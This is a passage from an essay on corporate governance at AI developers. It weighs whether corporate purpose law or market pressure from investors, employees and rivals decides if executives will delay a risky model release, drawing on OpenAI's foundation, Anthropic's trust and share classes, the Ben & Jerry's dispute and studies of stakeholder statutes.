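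Elhauge replies that managers already use all the slack they have. If stockholders will tolerate profits $1 billion below the maximum, managers will take the whole billion in pay, perks, leisure or pet projects. A manager who then wants to spend $300 million on the public has to give up $300 million of something else. Stockholders lose $1 billion either way, and the public gains. He adds that generosity does net harm only if managers overshoot the ideal by more than profit-seekers would fall short of it. Suppose the ideal safety budget is $1 billion and a company that cared only about profit would spend $400 million. If overspending and underspending are equally harmful, society would be worse off only if managers spent more than $1.6 billion.

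This is a good answer to stockholders who fear that legal discretion will make managers extravagant, but it is less helpful to someone who fears that managers will spend nothing on safety. If slack is fixed, executives who delay a model have to give up something they wanted more, and Elhauge claims only that they may make that choice. The evidence on donations also suggests that slack may not be fixed. A chief executive who uses gifts to befriend the directors who supervise him may gain more slack. A reputation for caring about safety could give an AI executive the same kind of protection, whether or not he ever delays a model.

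Room to sacrifice profit will lead to restraint only if the people who have it want to prevent harm more than they want growth, prestige or a quiet life, even when a rival is weeks from a release. The factory managers of the 1980s are weak evidence of what people who run AI companies want. Some AI founders say they entered the business because they were worried about the technology, which is an unusual reason to start a company.

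Even well-intentioned executives would have to believe that delaying a release makes the public safer before they gave up profit to do it. An executive who expects a less careful rival to take the lead may decide that it is more responsible to release sooner, and would then use any extra discretion to pay for more computing and a faster launch. The social pressure Elhauge describes would correct him only if he heard more often from people who might be harmed than from people who agreed with him.

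## The view that markets stop restraint before the law does

An executive who believes that a delay would make the public safer still has to consider what he might personally lose by it. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) argue that directors and chief executives gain almost nothing by helping stakeholders at stockholders' expense, and can lose a good deal. By stakeholders they mean employees, customers, suppliers, communities and others whom a company affects, apart from its stockholders. They argue that even if the law allowed any sacrifice of profit, few executives and directors would choose one, and investors would tend to replace those who did. They call themselves friends of stakeholders, and they want governments to protect the public because they do not expect companies to.

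### What directors and chief executives stand to lose

Nearly all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, pay their outside directors partly in shares. Bebchuk and Tallarita looked at 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, the association that had pledged to serve all stakeholders. In 2018 these companies paid outside directors an average of about $136,000 in cash and $183,000 in shares. None of the companies mentioned stakeholders when explaining to investors how they set that pay.

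Chief executives' pay follows the same pattern on a larger scale. At the 500 largest companies, the median chief executive received nearly $12 million a year, and shares and options made up about 60% of the average package. Bonuses depended mainly on financial targets. Three of the 20 companies examined tied bonuses to measures of stakeholder benefit, but only Duke Energy, an electricity company, stated a substantial weight for one. Employee safety counted for 19% of its bonus and environmental incidents for 0.5%.

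Directors also want to keep their seats and win others. In 1990, Pennsylvania passed a law that protected companies from takeovers but let them opt out. According to research that Bebchuk and Tallarita cite, outside directors who gave up some or all of the protection were three times as likely to gain another directorship within three years as those who kept it. A proxy fight, in which dissident stockholders put up their own candidates for the board, cost the median sitting director an estimated $1.3 million to $2.9 million in lost income. Funds are more willing to back the dissidents when the company's value is low, and a low share price also attracts takeover bids and activist hedge funds. Chief executives are more likely to lose their jobs after poor stock returns, and those who find another executive post usually get a worse one.

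Employees, customers and the public cannot reward a director in the same way, because they have no vote. Bebchuk and Tallarita admit that directors' interests still differ from stockholders', and that directors pursuing their own aims sometimes benefit employees by coincidence. The higher wages that Bertrand and Mullainathan found in companies protected from takeovers may be an example, but people who might be harmed by an AI model cannot count on such a coincidence.

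### How managers came to think like stockholders

These incentives are fairly recent. Rock (2013) writes in *Adapting to the New Shareholder-Centric Reality* that for much of the twentieth century, American chief executives typically chose their own directors, earned mostly fixed pay and faced little foreign competition. Many managers thought of themselves as serving the corporation and everyone with an interest in it. Rock argues that since the early 1980s, managers have largely come to "think like shareholders", at least in their most important decisions, mainly because of changes in business practice.

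Chief executives' pay changed first. In 1980 about 30% of them received new stock options, and by 1994 close to 70% did. Between 1993 and 2008 the median chief executive in the S&P 500 earned about $5.2 million a year and held the equivalent of $40.2 million in the company's shares. A 10% fall in the share price would therefore cost that executive about $4 million, more than three-quarters of a year's pay.

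Investors became more demanding too. Company pension funds had been passive stockholders, but much of their money moved to mutual funds, which were more willing to support activists. Under this pressure, large companies gave up defenses such as the staggered board, which lets stockholders replace only some of the directors each year. Among the 100 largest companies Rock followed, the number with staggered boards fell from 44 to 15 between 2003 and 2009. Companies also returned more cash to stockholders and borrowed more, so managers had less to spend without investors' agreement.

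Takeovers are the clearest example of how practice could change without a change in the law. Delaware's courts still let boards resist hostile bids, but boards had less reason to do so once a sale made executives rich. A typical contract promised a chief executive 2.99 times salary and bonus if somebody bought the company, plus immediate ownership of options that would otherwise have taken years to earn. Rock says that stockholders in effect bought out the managers' legal power to entrench themselves.

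This history is good evidence for the market view. Directors owed much the same basic duty in 1970 as in 2010, so the duty cannot explain why they behaved so differently. But legal changes did contribute. Rock mentions compulsory stockholder votes on executive pay, new stock exchange rules on independent directors, and a looser antitrust policy that encouraged mergers within an industry.

According to Rock, beliefs also changed, as business schools, judges and directors came to agree that a director's main job was to maximize shareholder value. In *The toxic side effects of shareholder primacy*, a reply to Rock, Stout (2013) says that well into the early 1990s executives of large companies saw themselves as stewards for customers, employees and society as well as investors. If this self-image independently affected their decisions, incentives explain only part of the change.

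### What is left when investors cannot remove a founder

Executives' shares give them less reason to refuse a single delay than these figures suggest. Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion orders the three-month delay, which sacrifices $0.7 billion, and its shares fall in proportion, by 0.7%. A chief executive with a $40.2 million stake would lose about $280,000, or about 5% of a year's pay. An outside director who had kept five years of share awards at the 2018 average would lose about $6,400. Anyone who thought the delay might save lives could accept either loss. The shares might fall much further if investors expected more delays, but for most executives the bigger threat is losing their jobs.

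The threat of a proxy fight or hostile bid is weakest at AI developers whose founders control the votes, because neither can succeed without the founders' support. Directors who want to keep their seats have to please the founders or, at Anthropic, the trust that can elect most of the board. Bebchuk and Tallarita draw mostly on companies with hired chief executives and widely scattered votes. Their evidence is a good guide to what would happen to such an executive who gave up profit for safety, but a much weaker guide to what would happen to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg or Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Any market pressure that stops founders like these would have to come from something other than shareholder votes.

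### Employees and suppliers with a stake in profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers a market-based explanation. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies tend to shed their social commitments over time.

Hart and Zingales start with stockholders who care about more than money. Suppose a share in a careful AI company trades at $100, and a bidder who plans to cut safety testing offers $110. A stockholder might gladly pay $50 to save the testing, but she owns one share in a million, so her choice will almost certainly not decide the outcome. She takes the extra $10, and so do the others. The board expects this, so it cuts the testing itself to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe they have a legal duty to maximize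 shareholder value, which pushes them to cut testing even without a bidder. A founder can resist this pressure by moving power from stockholders to the board or to a controlling owner.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong group when they limited stockholders' power. As private companies, they had no scattered stockholders. But they could not operate without skilled employees and computing suppliers, and they gave these "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, large stakes in future profits. Ordinary stockholders can vote, sue or sell, but superstakeholders can also withhold something the company needs to keep working. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

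Owning shares also changes what these groups want. An engineer on a fixed salary gains little from a risky early release and could lose her job if it ruins the company, so she has reason to favor caution. If she also holds shares that could multiply in value, she may prefer the risk. Young companies can rarely avoid creating this incentive, because they lack the cash to pay for scarce engineers and computing and offer shares instead.

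### How well this explains OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI provides a hard test of the idea that legal freedom protects restraint. In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company. The board had no stockholders and its legal duty was to the charity's mission, but it could not sustain its dismissal of Altman against opposition from the staff and Microsoft. The market view predicts this result, unlike the theory that the legal duty to stockholders sets the limit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that its explanation of the participants' motives is speculative.

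The superstakeholders were partly a result of a turn toward profit that OpenAI's founders had already made, which complicates the explanation. The founders began with a nonprofit and later decided that they could not compete without far more capital, so they created a for-profit business to raise it. Employees and investors received stakes only after that. OpenAI capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. For Microsoft's $13 billion that meant $1.3 trillion, so the cap would have limited Microsoft's profit only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world.

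Anthropic's employees also hold equity, and Google and Amazon have invested heavily in the company. Its trust has no financial stake in it, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds a weakness in how outsiders can make the trustees do their job. Anthropic's legal advisers say the company can sue the trustees, as can stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. Stockholders have a reason to sue trustees who damage the business, but not trustees who approve a profitable but dangerous model.

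Even so, the early 2025 chapter leaves open whether Anthropic will drift, and it describes no occasion when the company's staff or suppliers overruled the board. A defender of the theory could say that a board which expects resistance never provokes it. That may be true, but then both a revolt and the absence of one would fit the theory. A better test would be a long, costly delay that employees with large stakes opposed. The theory would fail if the board went through with the delay and kept its staff.

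Anthropic's stock market listing has also changed the situation the chapter describes. Employees who can sell their shares may have less to gain or lose from the company's future. The company now has the scattered stockholders that Hart and Zingales wrote about, but its founders' voting majority protects it from the kind of hostile bid they describe.

### Paying people for restraint

If pay pushes people toward profit, an AI company could try paying them for safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers a scheme in which employees receive shares after three years, with more if the company has met its safety goals and fewer if it has had accidents. This could work for harms that appear quickly, such as a biased model. But a researcher whose work contributes to a disaster ten years later would already have collected the shares. Making employees wait ten years would be safer, but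 few people would accept the job.

Safety also has to be measured. Bebchuk and Tallarita point out that even a company that cared only about its effect on the climate would have to choose between measures that often give very different results. Executives can influence that choice, and the Harvard chapter cites research showing that executives nearly always meet the social and environmental targets in their pay plans. An AI company that set its own safety targets could pay its staff for meeting targets it had always expected them to meet.

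### Executives who want something else

Critics of Bebchuk and Tallarita dispute that investors want only profit. Wachtell Lipton's *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), a memo from a law firm that advises corporate boards, objects that Bebchuk's position contradicts those of BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the largest fund managers. If these investors meant what they said, executives would have less to fear from them. Bebchuk and Tallarita answer that executives' pay still depends on stockholders' financial return, even if stockholders may care about other things. Fund managers' support has also proved unreliable. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that a backlash has since led many companies to retreat from their social commitments.

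*On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Savitt and Kovvali, 2021) defends a system that lets directors consider interests other than stockholders', and ends by rejecting what it calls Bebchuk's prescription of doing nothing. This is unfair to Bebchuk and Tallarita, who propose regulation. Still, incentives do not determine what every individual does. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that if norms were enough to keep executives working for stockholders, companies would not need to pay them in shares. That is a good reason not to rely on the conscience of the average chief executive, but a weaker basis for predicting what a few unusual founders will do, especially when nobody can vote them out.

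Some of those founders have said that they are not in business mainly for money, and have given up wealth or promised to. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This makes it harder to explain the founders' decisions by greed.

But a founder who has pledged to give away wealth still has reason to care about the share price. If a delay took 1% off Anthropic's share price, its founders would lose $1.5 billion, of which $1.2 billion would otherwise have gone to causes they chose. A founder who expects those donations to save lives has an unselfish reason to avoid the loss. Growth also brings rewards that do not depend on owning shares, such as influence and the chance to build the technology first. Altman, for example, led OpenAI's commercial expansion while holding no equity.

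## The view that law decides how much market pressure reaches the board

Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders can act on motives other than profit partly because investors cannot vote them out. The law allows this protection, since Delaware lets companies issue shares with unequal votes and the stock exchanges let such companies list. Some scholars therefore think "law or markets" is a false choice. In their view, legal rules on voting, takeovers and listing decide which investors can discipline which boards, so a fund may be able to help remove one chief executive but only complain about another.

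### The corporate governance machine

Lund and Pollman (2021) present the broadest version of this view in *The Corporate Governance Machine*. They argue that corporate governance in American public companies has become a system of law, institutions and culture that pushes boards toward shareholders' interests, rather than the neutral set of procedures it is usually taken to be. The legal parts they name are Delaware, Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Labor, and the institutions include the stock exchanges. According to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, the debate over corporate purpose had mostly centered on corporate law and on what cases such as *Dodge* and *eBay* require.

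Rules that never mention corporate purpose can still affect a decision about safety. The Labor Department, for example, oversees company pension plans, whose managers must invest for the financial benefit of the plans' members. A pension manager who personally supports a costly delay for safety may feel obliged to vote against the directors who ordered it. The SEC regulates which proposals stockholders can put on a company's ballot, and stock exchanges require most listed companies to have independent directors.

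The anti-takeover laws of the 1980s are good evidence for this view. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that wages rose in the companies these laws protected. The laws changed who could remove the managers, and the managers behaved differently even though they faced the same customers and competitors as before.

In *The Corporate Governance Machine*, Lund and Pollman predict that campaigns to make companies consider employees, communities and the environment will probably fail unless campaigners present their goals as good for shareholders. Rewriting the directors' duty would leave the rest of the corporate governance system in place. They suggest that several parts of the system would have to change together, driven by a change in culture.

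That prediction fits companies whose investors can vote. Strine's argument about power explains how an AI developer can avoid the predicted outcome. He pointed out that Delaware directors answer to stockholders because only stockholders elect them. But a company can set in its charter which stockholders vote, and on what. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this to give most of the power over their boards to someone other than their investors.

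### OpenAI's foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business, so investors who dislike a delay cannot vote out the directors who approved it. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the foundation can also veto major transactions, and its Safety and Security Committee can block any company action related to safety or security.

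Those directors must also disregard investors' interests when they decide questions of safety and security. OpenAI accepted this duty when it reorganized in October 2025, in agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. On other matters, the directors have a PBC's ordinary duty to balance several interests, which lets them put the mission ahead of profit.

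If OpenAI's board faced the three-month delay, it would have to set aside the stockholders' loss, whether $1.7 billion or $5 billion, and ask only whether the delay served OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity. The board could easily conclude that it did, since the delay would spare the public an expected $6 billion of harm. Directors could still refuse a ruinous delay because a bankrupt OpenAI could not pursue its mission. They could also argue, less convincingly, that smaller losses would hurt the mission by leaving less to spend on safety research.

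OpenAI began as a charity, so it did not design this arrangement from scratch to restrain a business. Fried and Reiter report that when OpenAI tried to curb the power of the foundation's directors in 2025, its legal origins made that difficult. This strongly supports the view that law shapes market pressure, because OpenAI wanted to attract investors and charity law hindered its attempt to loosen the control of directors whom investors could not remove.

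But the foundation and the company are not very separate in practice. All but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If they approved a release as company directors, they would have to change their minds to block it as foundation directors. The attorneys general are more independent, though they depend largely on OpenAI for information about its models.

### Anthropic's founders and trust

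Axios called Anthropic's being a public benefit corporation (PBC) more important than OpenAI's foundation. But OpenAI Group is also a PBC, and its foundation has more power over investors than the Long-Term Benefit Trust has at Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
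| F | The seven founders, through one company | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders' share decides general votes, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that selling more Class A stock does not dilute this share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can control it. If a majority cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders, so outside investors have influence only when the founders are divided.

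The trust's power is less direct. Its trustees do not run the company or set its strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. If the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees wanted to wait, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could delay the release or dismiss Amodei. The trust can therefore influence the company's direction over several years more easily than it can stop next week's release.

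The trustees have so far favored experience in business and government. The directors they have chosen include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. A drug company executive knows something about holding back a profitable product until it is safe, but he may have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell him when a model is dangerous.

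Nasdaq's rules add to the founders' influence. Because an independent trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and does not need an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, where she helps choose nominees for the board.

### Who can override the trust

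Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried and Reiter described this power in May 2026 as a "kill switch". Anthropic calls it a failsafe and had not published its full terms. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the charter in force in early October. That charter required the trust's consent before anyone could convert its special share into ordinary stock. The blogger presumed that the kill switch was in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

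The listing appears to have taken the power to override the trust away from outside investors. thezvi reads the prospectus as giving that power to the founders and employees acting together. The prospectus's cover page fits this reading, since it lets employees' Class E shares vote on certain limited matters and says the trust "generally" has the power to elect directors. The page mentions no override for outside investors. They hold 49.9% of the general vote, so they could not form a simple majority in any count that included the founders' share. They could act alone only if some other rule let them vote as a separate group. The investors' kill switch therefore probably did not survive in the form Fried and Reiter described.

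An override held by investors would mainly protect profit. Founders and employees might use theirs to end a delay, or to remove trustees who had become too friendly to investors. thezvi adds that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes therefore have charitable reasons to want a high share price, as the founders do.

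Protecting a board from investors can also work against safety, because it protects the founder's preferences, whatever those are. At Meta, stockholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. Because Zuckerberg controlled the votes, they could not force a change, even though the change they wanted would have meant more restraint. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

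Anthropic has also planned for a time when most of its founders have left. Their special share and the employees' Class E shares will then disappear, and the board will be divided into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Most large American companies have given up staggered boards, but Anthropic can adopt one because its investors bought shares without the votes to prevent it.

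### A duty to balance, and who can enforce it

As PBCs, both companies have a balancing duty instead of an ordinary Delaware corporation's duty to seek profit for stockholders. The public benefit that Anthropic's directors must weigh is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The directors who recorded in their minutes that a delay would cost $0.7 billion more than it was worth to the company would be in a much better position at a PBC, because they could openly say that they had weighed this loss against $6 billion of harm to others. Delaware's statute treats them as having met their duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a disinterested director's failure to balance these interests does not count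 as disloyalty in deciding whether directors are exempt from damages. The balancing duty could also let directors accept the $95 billion offer from a buyer that promised longer testing over a rival's $100 billion offer.

The same freedom protects a board that releases the model immediately. Its directors could say that they had considered the risk but given more weight to customers, investors and the benefits of the technology. A judge who cannot tell whether a delay is a good investment is probably no better at weighing lost revenue against a small chance of disaster. The duty therefore seldom forces directors to sacrifice profit, even though it allows them to.

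Few people can sue to enforce this duty. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC's shares can challenge the balance its directors have struck. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%, so at $100 a share, somebody with 20,000 Anthropic shares could sue. In a private company worth $1 trillion, stockholders would need $20 billion of stock. People who might be harmed by a model cannot sue under this duty unless they own enough shares.

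The investors who qualify have more reason to complain about too much restraint than too little. But Anthropic warns in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term, according to The Straits Times. Investors who bought the shares after reading this would have trouble claiming that a costly delay betrayed them.

Because OpenAI began as a charity, more parties could challenge it. The attorneys general can enforce their agreements with it without owning shares. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued, claiming it had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts. A claim like his depends on a donation to a charity, so it would do little for someone seeking more caution from a developer that had always been a business.

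### When mission guardians do too little

OpenAI's foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees are mission guardians, meaning that investors do not choose them and they can put the company's stated mission above profit. The usual criticism is that they will do too little. A company can pay managers for raising the share price, but it has no comparable measure of how much humanity has benefited, so it cannot easily reward guardians for doing their job. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves. Founders, investors, business partners and employees with shares all have reasons to press them to favor profit. Tallarita similarly argued in 2023 that even creative structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive at OpenAI, which needed so much cash.

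Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen, but they think guardians may also do too much. A director who loses nothing when investors lose money, and whom nobody can dismiss, may take a reckless stand. In the worst case, which they call double trouble, guardians hurt investors and set back their own mission. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

### The Ben & Jerry's case

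Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through shares with extra votes after it went public in 1984. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000. In the deal, Unilever agreed to a separate board for the company, controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever kept control of operations and finances.

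For about two decades the two sides settled their conflicts in private. In July 2021 the directors, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered those sales inconsistent with the social mission. Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. Lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel, including three between Unilever and the directors. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

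The directors also failed to achieve their own goal. The Israeli business had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew its license. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the business everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Three years later Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into another company, so Ben & Jerry's directors can no longer impose costs on Unilever.

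Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman in 2023, after which some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left and started competing companies. They conclude that a kill switch is a sensible precaution. Guardians who know that investors can remove them will be less likely to start a ruinous fight, though they will also be less likely to fight when it is necessary.

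### How much the case proves

Two failures are a small sample, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Unilever's unsuccessful bid for GSK's consumer health business, which became public in January 2022, also upset investors, so the fall in the company's market value cannot be attributed to the guardians alone. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the arrangement worked for two decades, which is longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed.

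The Ben & Jerry's directors may also have lost because of how the parties divided power. They could announce a policy, but Unilever still controlled operations and could make its own deal with the Israeli business. OpenAI's foundation has no parent company that could work around it. Yet the OpenAI board of 2023 also had full legal authority and still had to take Altman back. Guardians evidently need more than legal powers to make an unpopular decision last.

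It is harder to say whether the OpenAI board set back its own mission, because nobody knows what the company would have done if the directors had never tried to dismiss Altman. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI may well have become less safe. Harm to investors doesn't show that guardians have failed, since a company that appoints them has accepted that they may sacrifice profit. If the guardians of an AI company ordered the three-month delay and kept their seats, investors would lose $0.7 billion, but the arrangement would have worked as intended. If the guardians lost their seats and the next board released the model at once, the attempt would have cost investors money without making anyone safer.

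Fried and Reiter therefore make a better case against guardians who overreach than against guardians in general. A long record of modest delays might do more for safety than one dramatic confrontation, and it would attract less notice. But a guardian who always waits for a better moment may never act.

Companies also don't have to adopt such arrangements unless legislators require it. Fried and Reiter predict that few will deliberately install guardians whom investors cannot remove, because only Ben & Jerry's has done so and OpenAI inherited its guardians from its time as a charity. Investors' bargaining power also affects what founders can write into a charter. Anthropic could offer the public shares with a minority of the votes because demand was high. A weaker company might have had to give up more control.

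A charter is even less able to shield the board from competition. Fried and Reiter expect guardians at one or two companies to do society little good, because companies without guardians will quickly take the opportunities that the others give up. In the earlier example, where competition let the company give up only 3% of its profit, taking away the investors' votes would have achieved nothing.

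## Whether changing corporate purpose law changes conduct

Relaxing the directors' duty would also have achieved nothing in that example. Researchers can check whether real companies are in the same position by looking at what happened when legislatures changed the duty. If the law had been holding directors back, their treatment of employees, communities and others should have improved once the law allowed it, whereas it should have stayed the same if investors or rivals would have stopped them anyway.

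Constituency statutes, which let directors consider groups other than shareholders, come closest to an experiment on whether changing corporate purpose law changes conduct. Thirty-five states adopted one between 1984 and 2006, according to *Stakeholder Orientation and Firm Value* (Cremers, Guernsey and Sepe, 2019). In 26 of them the statute covers any board decision, and in the other nine it covers only takeovers and similar changes of control. None of the statutes now requires directors to consider these other groups. Connecticut's originally said that directors "shall" consider them, but the state changed the word to "may" in 2010.

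Directors who gain permission to help others may not want to, so unchanged behavior in this test doesn't prove that investors stopped them. The statutes also made it easier for boards to refuse takeovers, so a change in behavior might come mostly from managers' greater job security rather than the change in duty.

### What directors asked for when they sold

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, looked at what directors did with the permission when they sold their companies. They read the sale documents for 110 companies that private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2019, each worth at least $50 million and incorporated in one of 17 states with such a statute. Private equity firms buy companies to resell at a profit and often cut jobs, so employees had good reason to want protection. The directors were in a position to ask for it, since the typical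 negotiation lasted almost six months and the buyer improved its terms in 78% of the deals.

| Group | What the directors obtained |
|---|---|
| Stockholders | A median premium of 25% over the share price |
| Executives | A median of $13.05 million per team for their shares, plus $8.05 million in other payments |
| Employees | No limit on layoffs in 97% of deals; a promise to maintain the pay of those kept on, usually for about a year, in 68% |
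| Local communities | A promise to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of deals, and to continue local investment or giving in 4% |
| Customers | A promise to respect the existing privacy policy, in one deal |
| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |

Even these promises were weak, because 94% of the agreements barred outsiders such as employees from enforcing them. In one deal the buyer promised to keep the headquarters where it was for a year, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

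Accepting a slightly lower price in exchange for protections would rarely have endangered a deal, though directors might have feared that stockholders would reject it. If a share trades at $100 and the buyer offers $125, protections that cost 1% of the price would still leave stockholders with $123.75. Bebchuk and colleagues found 30 deals in which the premium exceeded 25% and holders of more than 70% of the shares voted in favor, and nearly all of these deals had no protections. The *Revlon* rule, which requires directors to get stockholders the best price in a sale, can't explain the lack of protections either. Courts in six of the states had expressly rejected that rule, and 95% of the 58 deals there put no limit on layoffs.

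They conclude that directors had no incentive to ask. This fits the market view, but it differs slightly from the claim that investors would have punished directors who tried. In the 30 popular deals, directors didn't make even a modest sacrifice, although the law allowed one and investors would probably have accepted it.

Bebchuk and colleagues can't count directors who refused to sell out of concern for their workers. They argue that such directors would normally have sold with protections for workers, since everyone could gain that way. This is persuasive when the buyer has several ways to make money, but less so when its whole plan depends on closing plants, because no buyer would agree to protections that ruled out its plan. They also didn't compare these sales with sales in states that had no statute. They didn't need that comparison to show that employees got little, but without it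 they can't say whether the statutes affected companies in other ways.

### What happened at companies that stayed in business

Research on companies that kept operating is more favorable to the statutes. In *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation*, Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016) compared changes at companies whose states adopted a statute with changes at companies in other states over the same period. After adoption, companies filed more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. Citations per patent rose by at least 6.3%, according to MIT News. Flammer and Kacperczyk favor the explanation that people experiment more when they are less likely to lose their jobs for failing.

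Cremers and colleagues asked whether stockholders gained or lost. They used 101,989 annual observations of industrial companies from 1983 to 2015, and compared companies in the same industry and part of the country whose states of incorporation had different laws. Their main measure, Tobin's Q, is the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. It rose by 0.072 from an average of 1.92, or about 3.8%. That would add about $720 million to the market value of a company with $10 billion of assets in its accounts. The gains were larger at big, complex and innovative companies, and those that depended heavily on relationships with customers, workers or lenders.

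Stockholders gained when directors became freer to favor others, possibly because the statutes made companies' promises more believable. Suppose a supplier must spend $10 million on equipment useful to only one customer. It will hesitate if a new owner could take over that customer and demand lower prices once the equipment is in place. If the customer's directors may consider the supplier's interests when a bidder arrives, the supplier has less to fear and is more likely to invest. Gao, Li and Ma (2017), in *Stakeholder Orientation and the Cost of Debt*, found that the statutes also reduced companies' borrowing costs, which makes sense if lenders had less to fear too.

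The law does seem to have mattered in these studies, but stockholders gained, so the studies don't show companies giving up profit. At most, they suggest that the old duty sometimes kept companies from making promises that would have been profitable. An AI company would similarly profit if researchers trusted it enough to accept lower salaries, but its directors might still refuse a safety delay whose cost the company would never recover.

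This difference also explains much of why the buyout study's conclusion was so pessimistic. As in the *Revlon* case, stockholders who are about to take cash and leave gain nothing from workers' goodwill, so any protection for workers costs someone money. Buyouts therefore show whether companies will sacrifice profit, while patents and share prices mostly reflect restraint that is profitable. The companies studied were also different. More than half of the buyouts were worth less than $500 million, while the gains in value were concentrated at larger companies. The buyout study also began in 2000, after most of the statutes had passed, so it could not observe what changed when they took effect.

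More innovation isn't necessarily good for safety either. If a statute encouraged an AI company's engineers to experiment, they might invent better safeguards or build a more dangerous model sooner.

### How solid the measured effects are

Other research found that the statutes made companies worse at deciding how much to spend. *Stakeholder Orientation and Investment Efficiency* (Bouslah, Liñares-Zegarra and Marhfor, 2025) studied American companies outside finance from 1975 to 2019 and found that investment became significantly less efficient after the statutes, meaning roughly that spending matched companies' opportunities less closely. The decline was mainly in spending on knowledge, with no significant change for physical assets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Stakeholder Orientation Affects Labor Investment Efficiency* (2024) describes a similar decline in hiring decisions, which was larger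 at companies at higher risk of takeover, where managers had more reason to win employees over to protect their own positions.

These results are consistent with the extra patents, since a company may invent more and still spend too much on research, but they are harder to reconcile with the rise in share value. *Stakeholder Orientation and Firm Value*, an earlier summary by Sepe, Guernsey and Cremers (2018), offers a partial explanation. It reports that the statutes improved employees' job security, but that the benefits were offset in companies with severe agency problems. On that account, whether the freedom helps a company keep its promises or waste money depends on how well the company is run.

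*State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2025) makes a more basic criticism, which concerns the method. Baker re-examined research on the wider group of state antitakeover laws, including those behind Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that managers protected from takeovers paid higher wages. Using newer statistical methods, he found little evidence that such laws had any consistent effect on companies.

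The trouble arises because states adopted these laws at different times. Ohio adopted its constituency statute in 1984 and Pennsylvania in 1990. A standard calculation partly uses Ohio's companies as a benchmark for Pennsylvania's, even though Ohio's law has already affected them. Suppose each law adds 1% to companies' value every year for ten years. After 1990, companies in both states would be gaining 1% a year, and comparing them would make Pennsylvania's law look useless. The same flaw can also make a useless law look effective.

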